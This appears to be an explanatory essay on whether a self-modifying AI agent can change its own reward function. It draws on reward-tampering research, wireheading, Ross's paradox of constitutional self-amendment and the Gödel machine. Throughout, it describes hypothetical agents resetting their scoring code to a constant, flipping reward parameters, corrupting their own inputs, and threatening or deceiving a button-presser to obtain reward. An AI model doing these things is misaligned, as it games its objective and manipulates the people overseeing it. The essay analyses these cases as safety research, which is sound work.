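# Can an Agent Change Its Own Reward Function, or Has an Earlier Reward Function Already Settled the Change?

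## What it means for an agent to change its own reward function

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Engineers often specify the goal with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what happens at each step, and build or train the agent to make those numbers large over time. An agent with enough access to its own program could rewrite any part of it, including the reward function. Can such an agent really change its own reward function, or did the function it already had settle what the change would be?

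*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. The agent submits strings such as "Knight F3" and gets back a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. The designer hopes the agent will play good chess, but because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that resets the agent's own scoring function to the constant 1. After that command, a win, a loss and an abandoned game all score the maximum, and the agent only has to make sure that nobody changes the function back. Whether the agent would issue the command depends on how it is designed to compare possible futures.

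### The parts of an agent

The environment is whatever the agent acts on and gets information from, which here is the text interface and the opponent behind it. On each turn, the agent picks an action ("Knight F3") and the environment returns a percept (the new position and a reward). The history is the full record of these action-percept pairs so far.

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its next action, given its history. For example, "when in check, move the king" could be part of a chess program's policy. Since a policy takes the whole history as its input, a program that plays better in its hundredth game than in its first may have followed a single policy throughout. Everitt, Filan and colleagues make this point about standard learning algorithms, which respond differently to the same position as they gain experience, but still use the same rule to get from histories to actions.

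The reward function in a simplified version of the chess example gives 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. A utility function is more general and assigns a number to a whole history of actions and observations. It could give the highest score only to games that the agent won without sacrificing its queen. A reward function is the special case in which the score depends only on the rewards that arrived. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, shows why the general notion might be useful. Suppose an agent gets its reward whenever a man called Bob pushes a button. A clever enough agent may threaten Bob, deceive him, or get somebody else to push it. A utility function can refer to the events that Bob cares about instead of the button, though Heinisch concedes that this is harder to write because someone has to define those events in advance.

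Most designs also count later rewards for less than earlier ones. This is discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full on the first step, 0.9 on the second and 0.81 on the third. An agent that receives 1 on every step for ever therefore has a total of

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

If each step yields at most 1, no history can score more than 10, so the constant function in the chess example gives the maximum score whatever happens on the board.

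The value function, finally, gives the expected total of future utility from a given point, and the agent uses it to compare possible actions. The value of an action is the utility expected on the next step plus the discounted value of the situation that follows. A quiet move that earns nothing now but forces a win two steps later has a value of 0.81, if nothing else earns any reward. The value is an expectation because the agent rarely knows how the environment will respond, so it has to weigh the possible percepts by the probabilities it assigns to them, which are its beliefs.

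In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) finds it increasingly useful to follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett and describe systems that plan and act over many steps as having goals and beliefs, because such descriptions help predict what the systems do. The regress argument requires goals only in this sense. Some readers will object that only software's operators have goals, and Levine agrees in the case of calculators and compilers.

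### Four things the phrase can mean

"Changing the reward function" is ambiguous, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between its meanings.

The chess program's command edits the code that computes reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study such edits in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. At each moment its reward is

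d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area),

where d and r can each be +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, but the program starts out rewarding rocks instead. If the agent walks over the user's tile, the two numbers go to their intended values. The grid also contains tiles that flip d or r when the agent stands on them. An agent that simply maximises the reward it receives will set both numbers to +1 and then collect rocks and diamonds alike.

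According to the paper, the mathematics of the grid does not distinguish d and r from other features of the environment. Someone has to interpret them as the reward function before anyone can say that the agent tampered with it. Heinisch points out that the memory holding a utility function may also change by accident or because programmers are correcting a mistake, but the regress argument concerns only the edits that an agent chooses to make.

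An agent can also leave the code alone and interfere with the signal that the code reads. If the chess program altered the board software so that it always reported a win, the reward function would be unchanged and would work correctly on a false report. The standard thought experiment is the delusion box, which Ring and Orseau introduced in 2011. It is a device that distorts the agent's perceptions before they reach the memory from which the agent calculates utility. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls it a precise analogy to a 1954 experiment in which a rat pushed a bar that sent current into the reward centre of its own brain. The word "wireheading" comes from that experiment. Yet Everitt, Hutter and colleagues list the same rat as a case of tampering with the reward function itself. Which label fits depends on whether the reward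 centre counts as part of the function or as the place where its input arrives, which is hard to decide for a brain.

Learning more about a fixed goal can look like a change of function from outside. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe a chess agent that does not know at the start which positions have high utility. It assigns probabilities to many candidate utility functions and treats each reward as evidence about which is the true one. Its ranking of moves may change a great deal as it learns, but the function it is trying to learn stays the same. The essay *value learners and wireheading* describes the update in such an agent as an abstract process, not a physical one. The agent's probabilities already determine which observations can change its estimate, and in what direction.

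This distinction is less clear for people and institutions, who are often unsure what they value. Decision theory usually assumes settled values. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) drop this assumption and prove that, under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values has strictly positive expected utility. It is not obvious whether such refinement uncovers existing values or replaces them with new ones.

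That leaves the meaning philosophers usually have in mind, in which the agent comes to pursue a different goal. A chess program that used to seek checkmate might come to seek long games. Editing the reward code changes the goal only if the agent uses that code's output to choose its actions. A goal might also change without an edit to any reward function, and a trained system may have learned goals that differ from the reward function its trainers used.

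*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a formal test for when a goal gives an agent reason to replace that goal, which the paper calls goal tampering. The test uses the original goal to value both the situation in which the agent has kept that goal and the situation in which it has acquired another. It then caps the second value so that it never exceeds the first. If the cap changes which actions are best, the original goal gave the agent reason to replace it.

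### The regress argument in ordinary words

Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Ghosts in the Machine* that an AI's decision to rewrite its program must come from the program as it already stood, together with whatever data it took in. He is answering a common first objection to building good behaviour into a self-modifying AI, which is that the AI will just delete whatever its makers put there. He replies, "And where does that decision come from?" The program is the AI, he argues, and there is no second mind inside the machine that looks over the program and decides whether it likes it. The result may still surprise everyone. The chess computer Deep Blue played better moves than its programmers could have written down for it, but the chain of causes behind each move started in their code.

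The regress argument begins with the point that changing the reward function is an action, just as moving a knight is. The agent chooses its actions by the function now in force, so if it swaps its function F0 for a new function F1, swapping must have ranked higher under F0 than leaving things alone. If the agent later swaps F1 for F2, it chooses that swap by F1, which was there only because of F0. The chain leads back to a function that the agent did not choose, because before it had any function it had nothing to choose by. For the chess program, that is the function its designer typed in.

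On this view, an agent can change the code of its reward function, but not freely, because its earlier reward function already determined whether it would make the change. Refusing to change the code is also a choice, and the earlier function determines it in the same way.

Suppose an agent also has a second, higher function that scores the reward functions it might have. It could then judge its present reward function to be inadequate and replace it, but this leaves open what could lead the agent to change the higher function. Adding a third function above the second raises the same question. Some people conclude that the puzzle is about words, because if an agent prefers to be rid of a function, that function was never the one by which it really chose.

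### Scoring the switch by F0 or by F1

Much of the disagreement about whether an agent can change its own reward function is over which function evaluates the change. In one online exchange, a participant imagines a machine whose utility function, F0, returns the number of paperclips in existence. The machine considers switching to a new function, F1, that would also make it care about stored energy. It predicts 10^30 paperclips if it switches and 10^32 if it does not. Measured by F0, switching would lose 99 per cent of the value, so the machine keeps F0.

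The other participant accepts the arithmetic but denies that it settles anything. He grants that the switch has very low value according to F0, but says its value according to F1 is probably quite high. He argues that a machine that fully understood its own workings could compare the available functions and adopt whichever would yield the most utility.

The chess program shows what each side is comparing. Suppose that with a discount factor of 0.9 it expects a total of 4 from playing on, as F0 scores it, and only 0.5 if it resets itself and stops trying to win. F1 is the constant 1. (The 4 and the 0.5 are invented; the 10s follow from the sum above.)

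| What the program does | Future scored by F0 | Future scored by F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps F0 | 4 | 10 |
| Switches to F1 | 0.5 | 10 |

Someone who scores both futures by F0 compares the 4 and the 0.5 in the middle column and concludes that the program should keep its function. A defender of switching compares the 4 in the top row with the 10 in the bottom row, scoring each future by the function that would be in force in it. F1 gives 10 to both futures, so the switch looks attractive only if one compares a score from F0 with a score from F1.

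The first participant replies that the machine was trying to make F0 large, not to collect utility as if it were a substance that different functions could supply in different amounts. The second suspects that this reply has a hidden premise. He says people have a standing goal of not changing their deepest goals and wrongly assume that a machine must have it too. The first answers that the paperclip machine had no such goal, because its function refers only to paperclips, and that keeping this function produces the most paperclips.

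Another remark in the same exchange comes closest to explaining the disagreement. Saying that the machine should adopt whichever function scores highest assumes that it aims to maximise whatever function is stored in a certain place in its memory. One could build such a machine, but one could also build a machine that maximises F0, wherever F0 is stored and whatever is later written there. The phrase "the function now in force" fits both machines, yet they would treat the bug in the chess interface quite differently.

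## Stating the regress argument without circularity

The two machines in the online exchange store the same function but use it differently, so an exact statement of the regress argument has to specify that difference. An agent's evaluation rule is the part of its design that determines whether it scores the future with its present function or a later one, and how it predicts its own later behaviour.

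### The premises and what follows from them

F0 is again the agent's first reward function, and F1, F2 and so on are the functions it adopts later. The argument has five premises.

1. At every step exactly one function is in force, and the agent can either keep it or adopt another.
2. Whatever the agent does, the function in force ranks that action at least as high as every other action open to the agent.
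3. The function in force, together with the agent's beliefs, evaluation rule and circumstances, fixes which action the agent takes.
4. Only the agent's own actions change the function.
5. The agent has a first step, and it did not choose the function in force at that step.

Adopting a function is an action, so premises 1 and 2 imply that an agent changes its function only if the function it has before the change ranks changing at least as high as not changing (the endorsement claim). Premises 1 and 3 imply that the earlier function, together with the agent's beliefs, evaluation rule and circumstances, determines which change the agent makes (the determination claim).

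People who find the regress argument convincing often also think that one constant goal must lie behind all the changes. The weakest form of this idea is the representation claim, that for any series of changes there is a single fixed function by which the whole series counts as optimal. This claim does not follow from the five premises and needs a separate argument.

F0 can endorse a change without determining it. Suppose F0 assigns a score of 10 both to keeping F0 and to switching to F1. Either choice satisfies the endorsement claim, so something else in the design has to break the tie, perhaps a rule that takes the first option on a list. A design can also determine a change that F0 doesn't endorse. The chess program that compares the 4 with the 10 adopts the constant function because of how it is coded, although F0 scores that future at 0.5, lower than the future in which the program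 keeps F0. Premise 2 is false of this program, so the premise holds for only some designs.

The determination claim is also weaker than "F0 had already settled the change" implies. Two copies of one program, with the same F0, can end up with different functions because only one came across the bug in the interface. If the program breaks ties with a random number, F0 and the rest of the design fix only the probability of each change, unless the number drawn counts as one of the circumstances.

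### Tracing the chain back

The regress is finite because it ends at the agent's first reward function, F0. Each move in the regress goes from a function the agent has held to the one in force when the agent adopted it. Induction shows that exactly n moves lead from Fn to F0. For n = 0, no moves are needed. Suppose the claim holds for Fn and the agent then adopts Fn+1. By premises 1 and 4, it does so through its own action while Fn is in force. One move therefore leads from Fn+1 to Fn, and n more lead to F0, for a total of n + 1.

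An infinite regress arises only if the agent must have chosen every function it has ever held, a requirement that the philosopher Galen Strawson uses in an argument about moral responsibility. Premise 5 rules out that requirement. The induction also assumes that the agent acts in separate steps. If an agent changed its function one minute after noon, half a minute after, a quarter of a minute after, and so on without end, every change would have another before it. The agent would then have chosen none of the changes using F0, even if F0 was in force at noon. No computer works like that, but the proof still needs the assumption of separate steps.

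F0 and what the agent encountered up to the first change fix F1, and F1 and what it encountered afterwards fix F2, so F0 and the whole run of events fix F2. Someone who knew F0, the rest of the code and everything the environment would send could work out F2 in advance. F1 is still a cause of F2, because a different F1 would have led to a different result.

### A chain of approved steps

Endorsement does not carry along in the same way. Suppose the chess program's F0 counts the games it wins in a day. F1 gives points both for winning and for finishing quickly, and F2 gives points only for finishing quickly. With F0 in force the program wins 10 games. With F1 it plays faster, gets through more games and wins 12. With F2 it resigns early most of the time and wins 3. By its own mixed scale, F1 scores stopping at F1 as 10 and stopping at F2 as 12. (All these figures are invented, and the program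 can reach F2 only from F1.)

| Function doing the scoring | Stop at F0 | Stop at F1 | Stop at F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | 10 | 12 | 3 |
| F1 | – | 10 | 12 |

A short-sighted program looks only at the next change. F0 scores staying at 10 and changing to F1 at 12, so the program adopts F1. F1 then scores staying at 10 and changing to F2 at 12, so the program adopts F2. The function in force ranked changing above staying each time, so the endorsement claim is true throughout. Yet F0 scores the final outcome at 3, well below the 10 it gives to doing nothing.

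A foresighted program works backwards. It predicts that adopting F1 would lead it to adopt F2 and end with 3, so it keeps F0. The two programs have the same functions and options, and differ only in how they predict their own later behaviour, which is part of the evaluation rule. A theorem by Everitt and colleagues, in the paper with the chess program, extends the result to chains of any length for agents that look ahead in this way and score everything by the present function.

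Scott Alexander tells a story with the same structure in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Gandhi refuses a pill that would turn him into a murderer. Someone then offers him a large sum of money to take a pill that would make him only very slightly less reluctant to kill. He accepts, because he could do a great deal of good with the money and would still be a pacifist. But more offers follow, and when he considers the next pill, he objects to murder a little less than he did when he considered the last one.

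Alexander compares this with playing the computer game Civilization for "just one more turn" until the sun comes up, where the passing of time has the same effect as the pill. He recommends committing early in the evening to stop at midnight. Midnight is a Schelling point, a choice that stands out enough for people to settle on it without further argument, whereas 12:10 stands out no more than 12:20.

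### If the function is whatever explains the choice

Premise 2 might be true only because of how "reward function" is defined. Suppose somebody watches the chess program reset its scoring function and concludes that it must have preferred constant rewards all along, so F0 was never its real function. They could say something similar whatever the program did. "Reward function" would then mean whatever explains the agent's choices, and the endorsement claim could not be false of any agent.

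A construction in the paper by Everitt and colleagues shows how easy it is to produce such explanations. For any policy π, it defines a utility function uπ that gives 1 if the agent's latest action is the one π prescribes for the history so far, and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that always follows π collects 10, the most that any history can score. If it departs from π only on the third step, it loses 0.81. So π is optimal for uπ, and this holds for every policy, even one that plays chess well on some days and badly on others.

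Everitt and colleagues state this construction for agents that cannot modify themselves. They use it to show that an agent that can change only its utility function can still bring about any change in its future policy. But the construction extends easily to changes of function. If we count each adoption of a new function as an action, we can let π be the ordered list of everything the agent in fact does, including its adoptions. The function uπ rewards each adoption when it occurs, so the whole series is optimal under a single fixed function.

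That proves the representation claim, but it also shows that the claim has little value, because writing down uπ requires already knowing what the agent would do, and uπ need not exist anywhere in the machine. An even simpler proof uses the constant function from the chess example, which gives every history the maximum score and so makes every series of changes optimal.

The endorsement claim is true by definition unless we identify the function before looking at the choice it is supposed to explain. This is fairly easy in the chess program, where F0 is the routine whose output the program uses to compare moves, and a programmer can find it in the code. We can then predict what the program would do if the interface accepted some other command, and the prediction can fail. The endorsement claim can also be false, as it is for the program that compares the 4 with the 10. In a brain, or in a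 trained network with no separate scoring routine, it is much less clear what would count as finding the function, and it is tempting to infer it from behaviour instead.

### Functions defined in terms of themselves

A different worry about circularity concerns functions whose definitions mention the function being defined. An agent might care partly about some outcome, with score r, and partly about how well things are going by its own function. If u is the function and k is the weight on the part that refers to u, the definition is

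u = (1 − k)r + ku.

Subtracting ku from both sides gives (1 − k)u = (1 − k)r. If k is not 1, dividing by 1 − k gives u = r. For example, with r = 4 and k = 0.5, the definition becomes u = 2 + 0.5u, and the only solution is u = 4. The agent therefore ranks outcomes exactly as it would if it cared only about r, even if we describe it as caring about its own satisfaction. If k = 1, the definition becomes u = u, which every function satisfies, so the agent still has no particular function.

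A self-referring definition can also be contradictory. No finite number satisfies u = u + 1. The definition u = 1 − u has the solution u = 1/2, but it has no solution if scores must be 0 or 1, much as "This statement is false" can be neither true nor false.

Even when a solution exists, an agent may not find it by repeated substitution. With r = 4 and k = 0.5, an agent that starts with the guess 0 and keeps feeding the result back in gets 2, then 3, then 3.5, approaching 4. With k = 2, the only solution is still 4, but an agent that starts with 5 gets 6, then 8, then 12, moving further from 4 each time.

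Most self-reference in this field is harmless. The value function appears in its own definition, but the equation can often be solved directly. For the agent that receives 1 on every step, with a discount factor of 0.9, V = 1 + 0.9V, which gives V = 10 without computing an infinite sum. Without discounting, the equation would be V = 1 + V, which has no finite solution. Code that refers to itself is also harmless, since a program can contain a complete description of itself.

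None of this lets an agent choose its first reward function. If the definition has exactly one solution, that solution is a fixed function and can serve as F0. If it has many solutions or none, the agent has no definite basis for choosing until a designer supplies the rest.

### Why no agent can choose among all policies

No agent can be free to adopt every possible policy, so a designer cannot avoid the regress by ruling nothing out. Suppose there are just three policies, and the agent's only actions are to adopt one of them. After one step there are three possible histories, one for each policy it might have adopted. A policy has to assign an action to each history, and there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to do that. So there must be at least 27 policies, not three, and starting with 27 makes the shortfall larger.

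Allowing infinitely many policies does not help. Suppose every policy is among the agent's options, and consider the policy that, right after the agent adopts any policy p, takes a different action from the one p would take at that point. This policy differs from every p in at least one situation. By assumption it is also one of the options, so it would have to differ from itself. Everitt and colleagues reach the same result by showing that the set of all policies would have to be larger than itself.

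They avoid the contradiction by having the agent choose among names for policies. A name could be any finite string of 0s and 1s, which an interpreter runs as a program. There are more policies than strings, so some policies have no name and the agent cannot adopt them. This would be a problem if no optimal policy had a name, but they verify that one may assume that an optimal policy does.

For utility functions, they avoid the circularity differently. They let a utility function score only the agent's actions in the outside world and its perceptions, with all record of self-modification removed from the history. The set of such functions can then be defined without mentioning the agent's power to choose among them, so all of them can be options for the agent.

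Under this restriction, no function can give points for its own survival. The model therefore excludes the hidden goal that one participant in the online exchange suspected, and if an agent keeps F0, it must do so because of what F0 scores in the outside world. Everitt and colleagues regard the restriction as an advantage, because some self-modifications are useful, such as those that speed up computation and leave behaviour much the same, and it might be hard to write a function that permitted those and punished all others.

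The limit on options slightly strengthens the determination claim. An agent's original design settles how the agent chooses among possible successors to F0. It also settles which successors are available, through the interpreter and its names.

### Alf Ross and the clause that amends itself

Legal philosophers have argued at length about a problem of the same form. The fullest statement is a 1969 paper by Alf Ross, a Danish jurist and logician, and *A Fossilised Constitution?* (Afonso da Silva 2004) restates its argument. Every law-making authority gets its power from a rule, and usually a higher authority issued that rule. A town council can pass by-laws because a statute lets it, and a parliament can pass statutes because the constitution lets it. The constitution's amending clause says who may change the constitution, but no higher authority issued that clause. Ross's example was article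 88 of the Danish constitution. The problem is whether the people whom the clause empowers can use it to change the clause itself.

Ross thought that this would be a contradiction. Ratti (2019), in *Three Kinds of Logical Indeterminacy in the Law*, lays out the reasoning in three lines, which come to this:

1. The legislature may amend the constitution by procedure Q, and only by Q.
2. By procedure Q, the legislature has passed a new clause, under which it may amend the constitution by procedure R, and only by R.
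3. Therefore the legislature may amend the constitution by R, and only by R.

Line 3 contradicts line 1, and a conclusion cannot contradict a premise used to prove it. Afonso da Silva also repeats Ross's example of a father who orders his son to stop obeying him. If the son acts independently because his father told him to, he is still obeying, and a new order could end his independence.

Ross also objected that rules that refer to themselves are meaningless. According to Clark's *Self-Amendment Paradox*, he thought partial self-reference was no better than total self-reference. The English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart disagreed. Suber's *Self-Application* reports Hart's view that a rule against amending anything in a section, "including this section", is meaningful because it also refers to other things. The equation for u supports Hart, at least by analogy, because u is undetermined when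 its definition refers only to itself (k = 1), but any weight on r determines it.

Ross still thought article 88 could change. He accepted that Danish politicians, courts and citizens all treated it as amendable by its own procedure, and he looked for a way to make sense of this. He proposed a higher norm that nobody had enacted and nobody could alter. It requires people to obey the authority that article 88 sets up until that authority names a successor, then to obey the successor until it names another, and so on indefinitely. Ross compared it to parents who tell a child to obey Miss A while they are out, and after her whomever she appoints. The child is following the parents' instruction whoever is babysitting. A new amending clause is then valid under the higher norm and does not have to follow from the old clause.

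The higher norm plays the same role for constitutions as the representation claim does for agents. One could equally say that an agent has a single permanent rule, "pursue F0 until F0 selects a successor, then pursue that", and that all its changes merely comply with it. Both face the same objections. Afonso da Silva objects that Ross never justified the norm's content, and that one could just as well posit a norm giving every citizen the right to resist any successor. *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (Suber, 1990), the longest study of the puzzle, treats the norm as invented to solve it.

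Norbert Hoerster asked what would happen if nearly all of a hundred generations had replaced their constitution's amending clause. People who wanted to know how to change the constitution would look at the clause their community currently accepts, and would not care about the founders' unwritten norm. Similarly, an engineer who wants to predict an agent's next move after 99 changes needs to know the current reward function, F99, and the evaluation rule. Knowing a permanent rule behind the whole series would not improve her prediction.

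Hart had answered an earlier version of the puzzle in 1964 by arguing that the old and new clauses do not conflict because they cover different periods. People use the old procedure until they replace it, and the new one after that. Ross replied in 1969 that the separation in time removes only the legal contradiction, which exists when two conflicting rules are in force together. The contents of the rules still conflict, which is why the new clause displaces the old one. Suber, in *Attempts to Dissolve the Paradox*, sides with Ross. For Ross, a rule is valid only as the conclusion of an argument, and an argument fails if one gives up a premise on reaching the conclusion. The repealed clause would therefore have to keep authorizing its successor, which J.M. Finnis named "transtemporal validation".

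Eugenio Bulygin put the point about time differently, treating the constitution before the amendment and the constitution after it as two separate sets of rules, so that the old and new clauses never belong to the same set. Ratti objects that this assumes the new clause has replaced the old one, which is true only if the new clause expressly repeals the old one or the legal order has a rule that later law prevails. Premise 1 of the regress argument depends on the same assumption about agents. If the chess program writes F1 over F0, exactly one function is in force afterwards. But premise 1 is false if the program stores F1 alongside F0 and nothing in the code determines which one applies.

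Hart's other reply seems to me the stronger one, and Suber agrees. Hart doubted that passing a law is a deductive inference. If it isn't, a rule of logic about premises and conclusions does not obviously apply to it. Suber agrees with Ross that there is a contradiction but denies that it matters to the law. By his count, 47 American states had used the amending clauses of their constitutions to change those same clauses, and no court had struck down any of the changes. He argues that a clause is law because officials and citizens accept it as law, whatever its logical relation to the clause before it.

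Suber, in *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, also attacks the view that all valid law must follow from earlier valid law. On that view, every valid law would need an infinite line of ancestors, and no law has one, so no law would be valid. The objection is sound, but the regress argument avoids it because premise 5 lets the chain start with a function that the agent did not choose. Suber adds that on the same view nobody could ever make new law, because existing law would already imply every law that could follow from it. This second objection is too strong, because one premise in his own reconstruction of an amendment is the fact that the required vote took place, and no existing law contains that fact. Similarly, F0 does not contain F1 and determines it only together with what the agent later encounters.

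The regress argument avoids Ross's contradiction as long as it is only about causes. F0 causes the agent to adopt F1 and can then disappear. F1 is in force because the agent's code now uses it to compare actions, much as, according to Suber, a clause is law because officials now use it. The contradiction returns only if one adds that F1 needs F0's continuing authority.

Legal writers also disagree about whether such a change breaks the chain of legal authority. Afonso da Silva holds that a new amending clause starts a new constitution, because an authority cannot alter the limits of a power it received from a higher authority. Barczentewicz (2019), developing Hart's theory, argues that a change that follows a legal system's existing ultimate rules comes from within that system. One could likewise ask whether the chess program is still the same agent after it adopts F1, but the determination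 claim holds either way.

Hart's distinction between two kinds of unlimited power affects what an agent will choose. A parliament with continuing power can make any law at any time, so it cannot bind itself permanently, while one with self-embracing power can also give some of its power away permanently. If the foresighted chess program can delete the command that changes its function, it can adopt F1 and delete the command in the same action, which F0 scores at 12. If it cannot delete the command, it predicts that F1 would lead to F2, so it keeps F0 and wins 10 games.

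## The Gödel machine, which may rewrite its own utility function

The foresighted chess program keeps F0 because it works out where a change would lead before making it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a general problem solver that does the same before changing any of its software, including its utility function. The machine rewrites itself only after finding a formal proof that the rewrite is worth making. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formal statements about their own provability. The design is theoretical. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), the practical systems that followed it use statistical estimates and tests instead of proofs.

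### The initial software and its axioms

The machine runs in cycles numbered from 1 to T, the end of its life. Its whole state is one string of bits, which holds a clock, the latest input and output, and the software. At each cycle, a fixed rule in the hardware computes the next state from the current state and the environment. The software starts with two parts that share the running time. The problem solver deals with the outside world, and may do so quite poorly. In a chess machine, it picks the moves. The proof searcher looks for improvements to the software.

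The utility function u usually gives the expected total of the rewards still to come:

u(state, environment) = expected value of r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T),

where t is the present cycle and r(t) is the reward that arrives in it. The designer can choose a different function, such as the total in the worst case, as long as a formal language can express it.

The searcher needs premises before it can prove anything about its own future. Schmidhuber gives it six groups of axioms:

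1. Hardware axioms describe how the bits change from one cycle to the next. One of them might be that the instruction pointer goes up by one unless the program jumps.
2. Reward axioms fix what counts as reward and what each computation costs. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total goes up by 3 whenever a certain two-bit input reads 11.
3. Environment axioms contain whatever the designer knows or assumes about how inputs respond to outputs. This may be only that they follow some unknown probability distribution from a given set.
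4. Uncertainty axioms supply ordinary arithmetic, probability theory and rules for handling strings.
5. Initial state axioms list the contents of memory at cycle 1, including the software.
6. Utility axioms define u.

### How the machine finds and checks a rewrite

The searcher runs many small programs, each of which tries to build a proof. It works in phases and gives shorter programs more time. If programs consist of 0s and 1s, a program of length n gets 2^i / 2^n steps in phase i. A program of length 3 therefore gets 4 steps in phase 5 and 8 in phase 6, while a program of length 5 gets 1 step and then 2. Shorter programs start earlier, and every program eventually gets as much time as it needs if the machine runs long enough.

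A program can extend its proof in only three ways. It can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or read part of the memory and record what it finds there as a fact. No instruction lets a program add an invalid step. Reading memory is useful because running code is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does.

A program can also write a candidate rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*. The searcher then needs to prove the target theorem, which compares two futures that differ in a single bit at some later cycle t1:

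u(state at t1 with the bit set to 1, environment at t1) > u(state at t1 with the bit set to 0, environment at t1).

If the bit is 1, the machine runs *switchprog*. If it is 0, the machine keeps running its present software, which continues to search for other rewrites. The theorem refers to a later cycle because checking a proof takes time. Once a proof is complete, a checking routine confirms that t1 has not passed, sets the bit, waits until t1 has passed and hands control to *switchprog*. In Zhang and colleagues' restatement of the design, *switchprog* may then overwrite everything except the clock and the inputs.

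### A program that contains its own description

The axioms describe the software, and they are also part of it. It might seem that the description must contain a description of itself, which must contain another, and so on without end. A finite program certainly cannot hold a literal copy of itself plus anything else, because the copy would have to be shorter than the whole. But it can hold instructions for producing the copy. The following line does this in English:

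> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction in the line will end up with the same line. The part in quotation marks describes only the first half, and the reader uses it twice, first as plain text and then as a quotation. A program that prints its own code in this way is a quine. John von Neumann found the same solution in the 1940s for a machine that builds a copy of itself. His machine carries a blueprint of all its parts except the blueprint itself. One part builds a new machine from the blueprint, and another copies the blueprint without interpreting it.

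Kleene's recursion theorem generalises the trick. For any computable procedure that turns programs into programs, some program behaves exactly like the program the procedure turns it into. A program can therefore print its own code, simulate it or prove things about it. The Gödel machine needs only the simplest case, printing its own code, since its software can include a routine that does this and supplies the initial state axioms.

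The utility function u is not circular, because it adds up rewards that arrive from outside, and its own value is not one of them. This is true even though the searcher has to predict how much reward its own software will collect, and that software contains u. In the equation u = (1 − k)r + ku from the discussion of functions that refer to themselves, the Gödel machine's utility function corresponds to k = 0.

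### The global optimality theorem

Schmidhuber's main theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent and can express the utility function. Under these assumptions, whenever the machine proves a target theorem, running *switchprog* now has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative.

The proof takes only a few lines. The target theorem compares one rewrite with keeping the present software, which includes the searcher. The utility of keeping that software therefore already accounts for every rewrite the searcher would find later. If waiting, say for a larger improvement, were at least as good as switching now, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not prove it.

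Suppose that a machine would earn 120 over the rest of its life if it adopted rewrite A, but 150 if it waited, because it would soon find rewrite B. It would then turn A down. If B took so long to find that waiting would earn only 110, the machine could accept A. "Global" therefore means best given the machine's searcher. A machine with a slower searcher has less to gain by waiting and might accept A where a faster one would wait for B.

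However, consistency alone does not make false statements impossible to prove, because consistent axioms can be false. Suppose an environment axiom wrongly states that the opponent resigns whenever the machine opens with a certain move. The machine can then prove, without contradiction, that it should rewrite its problem solver to open with that move in every game. So the theorem protects the machine only as far as its axioms are true. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes a related objection, that proofs about a goal in the outside world depend on assumed prior probabilities.

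### Why one test covers every level

A system that learns can also learn how to learn, and further levels can each improve the one below. In most designs, the top level is a fixed procedure that nothing in the system can alter. Schmidhuber claims that in the Gödel machine all these levels collapse into one. The problem solver, the searcher and the utility function are all part of the same software, and the same target theorem applies to a rewrite of any of them.

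One test is enough because the utility of switching depends on everything that happens afterwards, including further rewrites by the new software. In the earlier example with three functions, adopting F1 scored lower under F0 than keeping F0, because F1 would lead to F2. The target theorem for F1 is therefore false, so a Gödel machine with true axioms keeps F0, as the foresighted program did.

The target theorem concerns an expected total, so Schmidhuber slightly overstates the claim when he writes that a proof of it shows the change to be good for all the later self-changes it affects. A rewrite with a 99 per cent chance of gaining 50 points and a 1 per cent chance of setting off a later change that loses 1,000 has an expected gain of 49.5 − 10 = 39.5, so the theorem can hold for it.

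The collapse also removes the need for a second function to judge u and a third to judge the second, since u itself judges proposals to replace it. The first u still comes from the designer.

### Rewriting the utility function

The fourth kind of self-improvement that Schmidhuber lists for the machine matters most for the regress argument. The machine might change its utility function and even its target theorem, but only if the new ones are provably better according to the old ones. When a reader asks whether the machine could switch to a "bogus" function that promises large rewards for nothing, Schmidhuber replies that it could not, because it would first have to prove that the switch was useful according to its present function.

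Suppose a chess machine has 1,200,000 cycles left and has won 40 games so far. Its first utility function, F0, gives one point for every game won over the machine's whole life. Each game takes 900 cycles for choosing moves and 300 for updating the score, because F0 rereads the record of past games. The machine can therefore play 1,000 more games. It wins half of them, so this future scores 40 + 500 = 540 under F0.

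The searcher now considers F1, which counts only the games still to come and takes 100 cycles per game. The rewrite itself takes 10,000 cycles, which leaves time for 1,190 games and 595 wins. The searcher also considers a rewrite that installs a function with the constant value 1,000 and makes the problem solver choose its moves by that function. Since no move is then better than any other, the machine stops playing. (These figures are invented too, and they assume that the machine makes no other rewrites.)

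| What the machine does | Wins still to come | Future scored by F0 | Future scored by the function then in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps F0 | 500 | 540 | 540 |
| Adopts F1 | 595 | 635 | 595 |
| Adopts the constant | 0 | 40 | 1,000 |

The target theorem uses the F0 column. F1 passes because 635 is more than 540. F0 and F1 differ by 40 in every possible future, so they always rank futures in the same order. Switching to F1 therefore makes the machine faster without changing its preferences. The constant function fails because 40 is less than 540, and the theorem does not use the 1,000 that the function would assign under its own scoring.

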